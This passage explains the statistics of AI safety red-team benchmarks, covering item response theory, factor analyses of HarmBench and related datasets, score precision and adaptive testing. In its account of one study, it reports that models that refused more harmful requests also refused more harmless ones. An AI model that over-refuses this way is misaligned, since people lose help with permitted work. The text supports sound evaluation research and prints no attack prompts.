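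When monotonicity fails, so that better models agree with a question's official answer less often, the question may be faulty. Land and Bikel looked for such questions by fitting the four-parameter model to the answers of 114 language models on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong official answer, according to labels that a strong model compiled from several models' judgements.

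### Several abilities, and factor analysis

If resistance consists of several abilities, each chatbot needs a value of θ for each one. The formula becomes:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[a₁(θ₁ − b₁) + a₂(θ₂ − b₂) + …]))

Suppose half the items in the publisher's test are requests for dangerous instructions and depend only on θ₁, while the other half are requests for pages of a novel and depend only on θ₂. Every item has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0. Chatbot A has θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = −1, so it passes 88% of the danger items and 27% of the copying items. Chatbot B has θ₁ = −1 and θ₂ = 2, so its pass rates are reversed. Chatbot C has 0.3 for both and passes 57% of each kind. All three have an overall pass rate of 57%.

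An item can also depend on both abilities, so that strength in one makes up for weakness in the other. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of recognising a person by face or by voice.

Analysts can fit such a model in two ways. In an exploratory analysis, they choose only the number of abilities, and the software estimates which abilities each item depends on. In a confirmatory analysis, they assign the items to abilities beforehand and check how well that assignment explains the results.

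Factor analysis addresses the same question by looking for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that could explain why some scores rise and fall together. A score's correlation with a factor is its loading. If one factor explains all the correlations, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.42. If they correlate at 0.85 instead, they have something in common that the other tests don't share, and the analyst needs a second factor.

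### The HarmBench audit

Stewart and colleagues applied multidimensional IRT to HELM Safety, whose leaderboard combines four datasets in a harmfulness score. Three of the datasets were saturated, meaning that almost every model passed almost every item, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%. Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, had enough variation to analyse.

The table had 81 models and 398 items. Two language models had judged each reply on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted a reply as a pass only if both gave it the top mark. They then hid a random fifth of the cells, fitted each statistical model to the rest and used it to predict the hidden results. They repeated this with five different random splits.

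They scored the predictions by log-loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the statistical model gave to the actual result. A lower log-loss is better. Predicting a 67% chance of a pass for every cell would give a log-loss of about 0.63. The last column below converts each log-loss into a typical value of p.

| Statistical model | Abilities | Log-loss on hidden cells | Typical probability given to the actual result |
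|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 | 63% |
| Rasch | 1 | 0.330 | 72% |
| Three-parameter | 1 | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two-parameter, exploratory | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| Two-parameter, by type of request | 3 | 0.258 | 77% |
| Two-parameter, by subject of harm | 7 | 0.255 | 77% |

HarmBench's three types of request are direct (called "standard"), contextual and copyright. The model with a separate ability for each type predicted better than the best one-ability model in all five splits. The seven-ability model predicted slightly better still, but Stewart and colleagues preferred three abilities because the gain was too small to justify the extra complexity.

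The two-parameter model in the top row of the table includes the Rasch model as a special case, so it should fit the visible cells at least as well, but the published fit statistics imply that it fitted them much worse. The software probably missed a better solution, and a properly fitted version might have beaten 0.322. But the case for several abilities doesn't depend on that model. When Stewart and colleagues gave every item the same discrimination, a model with three abilities still beat a model with one, 0.263 to 0.330. They also checked the correlations between items without fitting any IRT model, and found more strong patterns than a single factor would produce.

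The copyright items stand out most, with ability on them correlating only 0.451 with ability on standard items, compared with 0.785 for contextual items. Stewart and colleagues think this is because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training. A model that never memorised a novel can't copy it out, so it passes without refusing.

They then removed the copyright items to see whether a single ability could explain the rest. A model with one ability had a log-loss of 0.293, and a model with separate abilities for standard and contextual items had a log-loss of 0.278. The two-ability model predicted better in all five splits, but the typical probability given to the actual result rose only from about 75% to 76%. Stewart and colleagues caution that this difference doesn't establish two distinct attributes. The contextual items could also behave alike simply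 because they share a format. Averaging standard and contextual items therefore seems to lose much less information than including the copyright items as well.

Half of the 398 items are direct requests with no attack technique, so the audit is better evidence of how models refuse harmful requests than of how well they withstand sophisticated attacks.

### Items that work differently for different developers

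Stewart and colleagues also looked for differential item functioning (DIF). Here, an item shows DIF if equally resistant models from different developers pass it at different rates. A difference in average scores is not DIF, because one developer's models may simply be more resistant.

The Mantel–Haenszel method tests for differential item functioning (DIF) by sorting models into bands of similar ability and comparing developers within each band. Suppose that, in the middle band, six of developer X's eight models pass an item and one of developer Y's four does. The odds of passing are 3 to 1 for X and 1 to 3 for Y, so the odds ratio is 9. If the item works the same way for both developers, the ratio should be close to 1.

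Among 398 items, some will have extreme ratios by chance. Stewart and colleagues therefore simulated 5,000 tables without any differential item functioning (DIF) and recorded the most extreme result in each. They flagged a real item only if its result was more extreme than 95% of these simulated results. They flagged 13 items on which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models differed when they matched models on a single overall ability, but only one when they matched them separately on standard, contextual and copyright ability.

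A single score can produce such flags, as with chatbots A and B. They have the same overall pass rate, so they count as equally able in the test, but A does much better on danger items and B does much better on copying items. If all of X's chatbots resembled A and all of Y's resembled B, many items would seem to favour one developer. Matching the chatbots on each ability separately would prevent this.

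Some of the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic may still be real. Stewart and colleagues warn that the separate ability estimates come from the same items they are testing, so they can absorb real differences between developers. Their results under a looser cut-off, which gives each item a 5% chance of a false flag, also suggest that some difference remains. Under that cut-off, 94 items were flagged with the single score and 50 with the three separate scores, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

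The same test flagged no items when it compared closed models with open ones under the strict cut-off. The large gap between their average pass rates (78% for closed models and 51% for open ones) therefore looks like a general difference in refusal rather than the effect of a few unusual items.

### Eight benchmarks and three factors

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked at how eight safety benchmarks relate to each other. They collected responses from 192 language models and fitted a two-parameter model to each benchmark, which gave each language model up to eight ability estimates. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 language models with complete results.

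One factor explained 47% of the variance in the ability estimates, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The benchmarks grouped as follows:

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks score replies |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | a language model as judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | a trained classifier or similarity measure |
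| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | a search for set phrases |

The names of the factors are only summaries, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge, and some fit poorly. Do-Not-Answer, for example, is a set of harmful requests but is grouped with a test of truthfulness. The three factors also match three ways of scoring replies, shown in the last column, which may be another explanation for the groupings. Two benchmarks that search for set phrases will make similar mistakes, and this alone could make their scores correlate. Rescoring all eight benchmarks with the same judge would show how much of the factor structure comes from the judges.

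The clearest result is that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which a model passes by answering harmless requests, correlated between −0.67 and −0.77 with ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

If resistance is defined as unrelated to over-refusal, at least 45% to 59% of the reliable variation in the harmful-request scores reflects something other than resistance. This estimate uses Cronbach and Meehl's method of squaring the correlation.

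This correlation would also make it hard to use Land and Bikel's method to find harmless prompts in a red-team test. They looked for items on which the better models do worse. But if the models with the best refusal scores also refuse harmless requests, they will pass the harmless prompts too. Those prompts will look like good items, so a tester would still have to read the prompts to identify the harmless ones.

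A strong negative correlation does not by itself require a second factor, because refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones can lie at opposite ends of a single scale, as the factor analysis treated them. The average correlation between the HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard scores is −0.18, but it rises to 0.78 if the OR-Bench-Hard score is reversed. With that score reversed, the combined score is a much more coherent measure, but it measures strictness.

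### Why the number of abilities remains uncertain

Stewart and colleagues conclude that one ability doesn't explain the results within HarmBench. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that one ability doesn't explain the results across eight benchmarks, but their main analysis assumes one ability within each benchmark. That assumption may be a reasonable approximation for HarmBench, because they used only 296 of its items, about the number left after removing the copyright requests.

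Neither study settles how many abilities there are. In the HarmBench audit, models with two to ten exploratory abilities predicted the hidden cells about equally well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues got different results from several standard criteria. Three factors were best on two criteria and two factors were best on another, while no solution fitted closely on a fourth measure. When they fitted IRT models directly to all the items, two abilities were best on one criterion, but predictions of new language models' results were still improving slightly at four. They conclude that there are at least two abilities.

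The answer also depends on which requests and models are included. Without the copyright requests, there would be one fewer ability to account for in HarmBench results. An ability can't appear as a factor if all the tested models have it equally, because their scores don't vary on it. If every developer trained its models to resist role-play equally well, the analysis would not detect role-play resistance, even though the models would still have it.

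### Few test-takers, many of them related

Psychologists developed IRT for tests with far more test-takers than items, but AI benchmarks often have more items than models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how much this matters by simulating results with known model abilities and item properties. They based the simulations on six widely used benchmarks and compared four estimation methods under 18,000 conditions.

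Traditional methods were sometimes too slow for large benchmarks. Methods that could handle the size sometimes gave unreliable estimates of item properties and even unreliable rankings, particularly when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve. Stewart and colleagues used one of the four methods, variational inference, for their 81 models. These problems make the strange result for the two-parameter model less surprising and are a reason not to rely on the exact log-loss figures.

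Discrimination is especially hard to estimate from few models. If an item happens to separate the stronger models perfectly from the weaker ones, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step, and the estimate of the discrimination parameter *a* grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the problem by splitting their models into two halves. They picked the 25 HarmBench items with the highest discrimination in one half and estimated the same items again in the other. Discrimination in the second half was only 38% of that in the first. Adding a penalty for extreme values raised this to 76%, and the published results use that penalty.

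Jiang and colleagues recommend that researchers simulate data from their own fitted model and check whether the method recovers the known values. Bulut did this for his coding agents, with simulated tables of about 27 or 54 runs. The estimated difficulties correlated 0.96 with the true ones, but he used a Rasch-type model, which doesn't estimate a separate discrimination for each item. Such a simulation takes the model's assumptions as true, so it can test whether there is enough data but not whether the assumptions hold.

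The HELM pool also contains closely related models, including two IBM models with and without a filter called Guardian, and two Claude models with and without extended reasoning. In the larger study, 36 of the 192 models came from Alibaba. If a developer trains the same habit into ten models, the analysis will treat it as ten separate pieces of evidence, and the habit may look like an ability or produce a DIF flag. Drawing on a list of open problems by Botter (2026), Stewart and colleagues warn that nobody has established how well DIF tests work for small groups of related models.

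Land and Bikel reduced the duplication by choosing models so that no two had results that correlated at 0.8 or above. This removes near-copies but doesn't make the remaining models a random sample. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) raises the question of what a sample of language models would be. A psychologist can sample adults in France, but there is no comparable population of models. Estimates of difficulty and the number of factors therefore describe only the models researchers happened to test.

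### A different theory of ability

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that item response theory (IRT) replaces one theory of ability with another, rather than simply measuring a model's ability more accurately than an average does. An average treats ability as expected performance on a set of items, while IRT treats it as a hidden quantity that produces the answers.

Two chatbots can pass the same share of items and still get different ability estimates from the two-parameter model. Suppose a test has four items of equal difficulty (b = 0), two with a discrimination of 2 and two with a discrimination of 0.5. One chatbot passes only the two high-discrimination items, and another passes only the two low-discrimination items. Both pass half the items, but the model's best estimates of their abilities are about 0.86 for the first and −0.86 for the second.

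This weighting is questionable for safety because an item's discrimination depends on how well its results agree with those of the other items, not on how much harm a failure would cause. The publisher might care most about leaks of customers' addresses, but if few other items produce results similar to those of the address items, IRT will give the address items little weight. That would undo the weights the publisher chose in its test specification.

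Jo and Wilson also argue that language models break an assumption both theories share, that a human test-taker's unexplained mistakes are random noise. A language model's mistakes often depend systematically on the wording of the question, the sampling settings or the earlier conversation. If one person writes all the attacks in the same style, part of the model's estimated ability may reflect its response to that style, and adding more attacks by the same writer won't remove the error.

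In Jo and Wilson's experiment with seven open models, averages and IRT mostly agreed on the ranking. They recommend that evaluators say which theory they are using and check whether another would change the conclusion, but they do not claim that one theory is best. The average is the right quantity for measuring a criterion, such as the share of endings leaked. The number of underlying abilities matters only for claims about a construct, such as resistance.

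### Good rankings without a single attribute

One-dimensional models reproduce safety rankings closely, which seems to support using single scores. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) fitted a two-parameter model with one ability to each of several safety benchmarks. The rankings by estimated ability and by ordinary score had correlations between 0.97 and 1.00.

This agreement between rankings is weak evidence that each benchmark measures one attribute, because the statistical models almost guarantee it. In a Rasch model, if every language model attempted every item, estimated ability depends only on the number of items passed, so ranking by ability must give the same order as ranking by that number. In the two-parameter model, estimated ability depends on a weighted count of items passed, which usually gives a similar order. The rankings would agree in the same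 way on a test that mixed two unrelated abilities. Bulut found that abilities from the Rasch and two-parameter models correlated 0.995 for coding agents, so the ranking hardly depends on which of the two is used. But both models assume a single ability, so the correlation doesn't test that assumption.

A one-dimensional statistical model can also give very different ability estimates to language models whose pass rates are almost equal. On the Anthropic Red Team dataset, 67 of 77 models passed more than 95% of the items, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. These estimates depend heavily on the few items each model failed, so a handful of harmless prompts or misjudged replies could change the ranking of the top models.

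A single scale is still useful for reproducing an average, because short tests built on one need far fewer items. A chatbot that passes 80% of both the danger items and the copying items will rank above chatbots A, B and C on any sensible scale. But A and B will be tied, even though a publisher that mainly fears losing its copyright should choose B.

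## Resampling and simulated adaptive tests: how precise is a score?

Every red-team score depends partly on luck, because a tester who picked other prompts, or sent the same ones on another day, would get a slightly different number. The standard error is roughly how far an estimate typically falls from the quantity it estimates. For a success rate *p* from *n* independent responses, it is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

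The publisher's success rate of 24% (12 of 50 items) has a standard error of √(0.24 × 0.76 / 50), or about 6 percentage points. An estimate falls within two standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time, so the result is compatible with rates from about 12% to 36%. If the rival's 40% also came from 50 items, the 16-point gap between the chatbots would have a standard error of about 9 points, too large to establish that they differ. These margins don't include any bias in the judge, which does not shrink as the test grows.

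### Several attacks on each seed prompt

The formula assumes the responses are independent, but red-team tests often attack each seed prompt in several ways. If a chatbot has no information about a novel, all ten attempts to make it reveal the ending will fail, and the last nine add almost no evidence.

The within-seed correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results for one seed prompt are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results for different seed prompts, and 1 if every attack on a seed prompt gives the same result. With *m* responses per seed prompt, the full set is worth this many independent responses:

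effective number = total responses / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a tester attacks 300 seed prompts in ten ways each, and 20% of the 3,000 responses are successes. If responses to the same seed prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the 3,000 responses give as much precision as 3,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 811, independent ones. The standard error is 1.4 points, about twice the 0.7 points that the simple formula gives for 3,000. The table shows other ways to allocate the testing effort, with the same success rate and correlation.

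| Seed prompts | Attacks on each | Total responses | Effective number | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 2.3 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 811 | 1.4 |
| 300 | 100 | 30,000 | 977 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 1,875 | 0.9 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.7 |

Further attacks on the same 300 seed prompts soon stop helping, because the effective number cannot exceed 300 / 0.3, or 1,000. Writing new seed prompts helps more. The calculation treats the ten attack techniques as the only ones of interest. A tester who wants to make a claim about attack techniques in general has a sample of only ten, however many seed prompts she uses.

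Testing two models on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise. According to *MARO* (2026), Miller recommended in 2024 that evaluators use clustered standard errors and compare models question by question. Suppose two chatbots face the same 300 attacks, one per seed prompt, and 42 attacks succeed on both, 18 only on the first and 36 only on the second. The success rates are 20% and 26%. Treating the results as separate samples gives the 6-point difference a standard error of 3.4 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The paired calculation ignores the prompts on which the chatbots agree and gives a standard error of 2.4 points, which puts the difference just outside the usual margin for chance.

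*GuidedBench* (2025) used a bootstrap to check whether 200 prompts were enough to compare attacks. A bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results to see how much the success rate varies. The 95% intervals were 6.2 points wide on average, and *GuidedBench* concluded that 200 prompts could reliably separate attacks whose rates differ by more than 10 points. That average may understate the uncertainty for some attacks. With pass-or-fail scoring, the simple formula for a 95% interval gives a width of 11 points for a success rate of 20% and 14 points for a rate of 50%.

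### How much scores move between runs

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 plain harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds each (a random seed is a number that starts a computer's sequence of random choices). A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

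Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got more than one label across the 20 replies. Some of these requests varied only between refusal and partial compliance. The average share of requests with more than one label fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when partial compliance was counted as compliance, and to 11.4% when it was counted as refusal.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the most common label among all 20 replies 92.5% of the time. The error in a one-reply test's overall success rate can be much smaller than 7.5 points, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If 66 of the 876 labels (7.5%) were wrong and each was equally likely to err either way, the net error would typically be about 8 requests, or 1 point. Unstable replies are a bigger problem for claims about individual prompts, including the item properties that an IRT analysis estimates from one reply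 per model.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but does not remove it. Over five runs, 5% to 12% of requests still got different labels, compared with 13% to 24% at a temperature of 1.0. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical text in all five runs for only 17.6% of requests, probably because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware.

The judge also added noise. Qwen gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, and for nine of those requests the judge labeled the identical replies differently. In *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), by contrast, a judge that scored the same outputs three times gave nearly constant results. Larsen's judge ran at a temperature of 1.0, which may explain some of its inconsistency. Evaluators can easily check a judge's consistency by rescoring a sample of saved replies.

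Temperature can also change the average, though not always in the same direction. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) drew 100 replies to each prompt at each temperature and found that the failure rate rose from 5.5% at a temperature of zero to 7.6% at 1.0. Larsen found the lowest compliance rate at 1.0, possibly because the replies were less coherent.

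Broadwater argues that tests with three or fewer replies per prompt understate the risk. They do understate an any-of-K rate (the share of prompts that produce at least one failure in K replies), but not the average failure rate, which even one reply per prompt estimates without bias.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes an audit that scores a model's safety from 0 to 100. For safe models, the score from one run typically differed from the ten-run score by 8.3 points, and the score from nine runs differed by 0.9 points. The paper concludes that ten runs are enough to make scores stable to within about a point.

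But the nine-run figure is small mainly because the nine-run and ten-run averages share nine runs. If the score is an average over runs, leaving one run out moves it by exactly a ninth of that run's distance from the ten-run average, so a typical distance of 8.3 points becomes a shift of 0.9. A more useful measure is how far a second set of ten runs would fall from the first. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical single-run miss of 8.3 points implies a standard error of about 3.5 points for a ten-run average. A difference of 5 points between two models, the smallest the study is meant to detect, could then easily be due to chance.

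Scores on tests of agents can vary even more. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of a 95-task tool-use benchmark, which is not a safety test. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If task outcomes were independent, the standard deviation could not exceed 4.7 points, so something may have affected whole runs, although 23 runs are too few to be sure.

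Repeating a test reduces the error from random replies but not the error from the choice of prompts. Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both errors for 16 models on 99 programming problems. Unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. In the example of 300 seed prompts, unlimited attacks would narrow the interval by up to 45%, because results for the same seed prompt have a correlation of only 0.3, compared with about 0.75 for Zhou and Wen's median model.

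### These prompts, or all prompts like them

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, published AI 800-3, a statistical guide for AI evaluators. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the guide, distinguishes a model's performance on the questions in a benchmark (benchmark accuracy) from its performance on the wider population of similar questions (generalised accuracy). Evaluators often confuse the two.

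The distinction changes the standard error. The two chatbots from the earlier example both have a one-shot rate of 20%, but the unpredictable one might leak any ending, while the consistent one always leaks the endings of the same novels. A tester tries 50 novels from a large catalogue and gets a rate of 20% for both.

| Claim about | Replies per novel | Standard error, unpredictable chatbot | Standard error, consistent chatbot |
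|---|---|---|---|
| These 50 novels | 1 | 5.7 points | 0 |
| These 50 novels | 10 | 1.8 points | 0 |
| The whole catalogue | 1 | 5.7 points | 5.7 points |
| The whole catalogue | 10 | 1.8 points | 5.7 points |

The consistent chatbot would give the same result on these novels every time, but another 50 novels might include more or fewer that it leaks. A tester who reran the test and saw no change could wrongly conclude that the chatbot leaks exactly 20% of the whole catalogue.

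The simple formula suits claims about the wider population, but NIST warns that its intervals are too wide for claims about the benchmark itself. In NIST's analysis of 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. NIST also recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, which estimate question difficulty along with model ability. Mixed models can give narrower intervals, but they rest on more assumptions. They also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question, as the table does for the two chatbots.

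Most claims about red-team scores concern a wider population of prompts than the ones tested. The usual confidence interval is calculated as if the tester had drawn the prompts at random from that population. Bean and colleagues found that few benchmarks include any items chosen this way, so the interval is often too narrow.

### Choosing each item from the answers so far

A tester can also gain precision by asking more useful questions. An adaptive test draws on an item bank, a stock of items whose difficulty and discrimination someone has already estimated, and uses each result to choose the next item. Schools and licensing bodies use such tests for people. The procedure has five steps:

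1. Estimate the chatbot's ability. Before the first item, this is usually the average, 0.
2. Choose the unused item that would give the most information at that ability.
3. Send the prompt and judge the reply.
4. Update the estimate and its standard error.
5. Stop if the standard error is small enough or the budget has run out. Otherwise, return to step 2.

In the two-parameter IRT model, an item's Fisher information measures how much its result would narrow down the ability estimate:

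information = a²P(1 − P)

Here *a* is the item's discrimination and P is the chatbot's probability of passing. The term P(1 − P) is largest when P = 0.5, because the tester learns little from a result she could have predicted. Discrimination has an even larger effect because the formula squares it. At the same P, one item with *a* = 2 gives as much information as 16 items with *a* = 0.5.

Information from different items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the total. Consider ten items with *a* = 1.5:

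- If the items match the chatbot's ability, so that P = 0.5, each gives 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.5625 units. The total is 5.6 and the standard error is 0.42.
- If they are too easy, so that P = 0.95, each gives 2.25 × 0.0475 = 0.107 units. The total is 1.07 and the standard error is 0.97.

It would take 53 of the easy items to equal the precision of the ten well-matched ones. Adaptive testing helps only if the bank contains suitable items, so a bank of weak attacks will measure a highly resistant chatbot poorly, whatever order they are given in.

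For example, suppose every item has *a* = 1.5, and the tester starts by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first item has a difficulty of 0. The chatbot resists the attack, so its estimated ability rises to 0.49, with a standard error of 0.82. The next item has a difficulty of 0.5. This attack succeeds, so the estimate falls to 0.13 and the standard error to 0.69.

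The starting assumption, that the chatbot resembles those already tested, counts as one unit of information. Including it would reduce the standard error on the ten easy items to 0.70, but the assumption is questionable for a model with a new kind of defence.

In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this procedure to five tests of knowledge and reasoning. Their program chose each item at random from the five most informative, to avoid relying too heavily on a few kinds of item. It used at least 30 items and stopped when the standard error reached a set limit or after 500 items. With the strictest limit, 0.1, it used an average of 41 of the 5,600 items in HellaSwag, a reasoning benchmark.

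### Simulated adaptive tests on safety benchmarks

In its chapter, the Stanford AIMS Lab expects an adaptive red-team test to match the precision of a fixed one with a third to a half as many items. In simulations with real safety data, the reduction in items varied much more.

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues ran such simulations on six benchmarks. They set aside ten language models at random, estimated the item properties from the others, and ran an adaptive test on each of the ten by looking up its stored results. They compared the adaptive test's ranking of the ten with the full benchmark's ranking, and repeated this with 70 to 100 random splits. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order. The table shows the smallest number of items they tried at which the adaptive test reached a correlation of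 0.90.

| Benchmark | Items in full | Items used | Agreement, adaptive | Agreement, same number of random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 (threshold not reached) | 0.97 |

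Adaptive testing saved 99.9% on AIR-Bench compared with running the full benchmark, but much of that saving doesn't depend on adaptive selection. With 38 items, random selection reached 0.93 and adaptive selection 0.94. On HarmBench, adaptive selection was no better than random. On SafetyBench, it did worse than random selection, which passed 0.90 with about 556 items.

Spagliardi and colleagues expected adaptive testing to help most when a benchmark's items differ widely in discrimination, because a few items are then very informative. AIR-Bench fits this expectation, but adaptive choice also helped on SimpleSafety, whose items differ least in discrimination, and failed on SafetyBench, whose items differ a great deal. SafetyBench had results from only 29 models, which left 19 for estimating the properties of more than 11,000 items. This may partly explain the failure, though WMDP also had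 only 29 models.

An agreement of 0.90 among ten models also allows more mistakes than it may seem to. If the models swapped places in pairs, first with second, third with fourth and so on, the correlation would still be 0.94. If the safest model fell to fourth place and the next three each moved up one, it would be 0.93. Agreement at this level is enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not enough for a buyer choosing between the top two.

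Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran similar simulations with more models, mainly to measure how well a short test predicts the full score. About ten adaptively chosen items predicted scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than the same number chosen at random. The rankings from those ten items agreed with the full rankings at 0.92 to 0.94. With 25 items, the reduction in error fell to between 4% and 21%. By 50 items, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

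The two studies seem to disagree about HarmBench, but they used different sets of its items and measured success differently. They agree that adaptive testing has the greatest advantage when the test is very short. One reason is that an adaptive test uses the most informative items first and soon runs out of them. Another may be that a random sample estimates the full average directly, so its error keeps shrinking as items are added, while an adaptive test's score retains any error from the statistical model that converts abilities into scores.

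A fixed short test is a simpler alternative. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three 25-item tests, one for each of their three factors. The test of refusal strictness had an error of 0.047, compared with 0.062 for random items, but for contextual harm the errors were almost equal, at 0.065 and 0.067. Every model answers the same questions, and an auditor can read all of them. But the test loses its value if a developer trains on those 25 prompts.

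### Errors in the item bank

The program treats the estimated item properties as exact. When the estimates come from few models, some items look more discriminating than they are. Because the program selects items with high estimated discrimination, it tends to choose those with the largest overestimates.

In the split-half check by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, apparent discrimination fell more on AdvBench than on HarmBench. The top 25 AdvBench items kept 28% of theirs, or 68% with the penalty for extreme values.

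Errors this large make scores look more precise than they are. Ten well-matched items with an estimated discrimination of 1.5 seem to give a standard error of 0.42. If their true discrimination is 68% of that estimate, the standard error is actually 0.62. If it is 28%, the standard error is 1.5, which is larger than the spread of abilities among ordinary models. A test that stops when the calculated standard error is small would therefore stop too early.

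Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, simulated item banks with between 25 and 1,000 models and found that the error in item properties fell with the square root of the number of distinct models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Collecting more replies from the same models measures those models better but does not increase the number of models. They also point out that standard errors calculated from a fixed item bank leave out the uncertainty in the bank itself.

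Item banks also become outdated as new models are released. Li and colleagues estimated item properties for ARC, a science test, from 2,998 models released before May 2024 and used them to test 322 later ones. With the strictest stopping rule, the average error in ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. Attack prompts may become outdated faster than science questions, because developers can train new models to resist published attacks. An attack that once separated strong models from weak ones may then fail on all of them.

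### What a short test leaves out

The publisher's specification covers nine combinations of forbidden result and attack technique. If the role-play items about murderers have the highest discrimination, an adaptive test may consist almost entirely of them and contain no request for a customer's address. AIR-Bench has 314 categories of risk, so a six-item test leaves at least 308 of them untested, however well it reproduces the ranking.

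Content balancing is the usual remedy. Before each choice, the program finds the part of the specification furthest below its intended share and picks the most informative item from it. In a 20-item test with the publisher's weights, ten items would be about murderers, five about copying and five about customers' details. Some of these items will be less informative than those chosen by information alone, so the ability estimate will be less precise. Li and colleagues recommend content balancing for shortened benchmarks, although the procedure they published selects by information alone.

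Spagliardi and colleagues tried a related restriction in one of their fixed tests, which had to take items evenly from four difficulty levels. This raised agreement from 0.82 to 0.91 on SafetyBench but lowered it from 0.88 to 0.84 on AIR-Bench. However, balancing by difficulty does not guarantee coverage of different harms.

Short tests are also bad at finding rare failures. If a chatbot fails 1% of the items in a bank, ten randomly chosen items will miss all the failures 90% of the time, and 50 items will miss them 61% of the time. It takes about 300 items to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Adaptive selection can make this worse, because an item that nearly every earlier model passed carries little information about ranking. Both safety studies removed items on which the models' results did not vary, but a safety team would want to know if a new model became the first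 to fail such an item.

The ability estimates also don't reflect severity, because Spagliardi and colleagues reduced every graded judgement to safe or unsafe. A slightly careless reply counted the same as a full set of dangerous instructions, so two models could have the same estimated ability even though only one of them gives dangerous instructions.

### Stored answers and live attackers

Both safety studies replayed stored answers to fixed prompts. The adaptive program chose which stored result to look at next, but it did not collect new replies or reword attacks. A real attacker can rewrite a prompt after a refusal. These simulations therefore show how efficiently a tester can search a bank of existing results, but they provide little evidence of how well a chatbot withstands someone who adapts.

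Replaying also makes agreement look better than it would be in a fresh test. If a model gave an unusual reply, or the judge misread one, it affects both the short test and the full score. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from the same commercial services again, the median service's results changed on 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items and 25% of TruthfulQA items. The second figure is high partly because small differences in wording can change the result under TruthfulQA's scoring method.

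A short test also has the same faults as the benchmark it reproduces. If a judge counts invented endings as leaks, an adaptive test can very accurately predict the inflated leak rate from ten items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues make this point about their own tests, which show that a few items can reproduce a benchmark's results but not that those results predict safety in use.

When the composite score was a plain average of all eight benchmarks, the ranking from 25 random items agreed with the full ranking at 0.65. Reversing the scores on the over-refusal benchmark, which otherwise partly cancel out the refusal tests, raised the agreement to 0.82. This improved agreement more than replacing random selection with any of the item-selection methods tested.

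## Comparison with other measures: does the score track safety?

To find out whether a red-team score tracks safety, researchers have to compare it with evidence from outside the benchmark.

Suppose the publisher has several candidate chatbots, each with a score for keeping endings secret. It could check the scores in four ways:

- Convergent evidence: it hires people to spend two hours trying to get an ending out of each chatbot by any method. Chatbots with better scores should give away fewer endings.
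- Discriminant evidence: it gives the chatbots a grammar quiz. The secrecy scores should not follow the quiz results closely.
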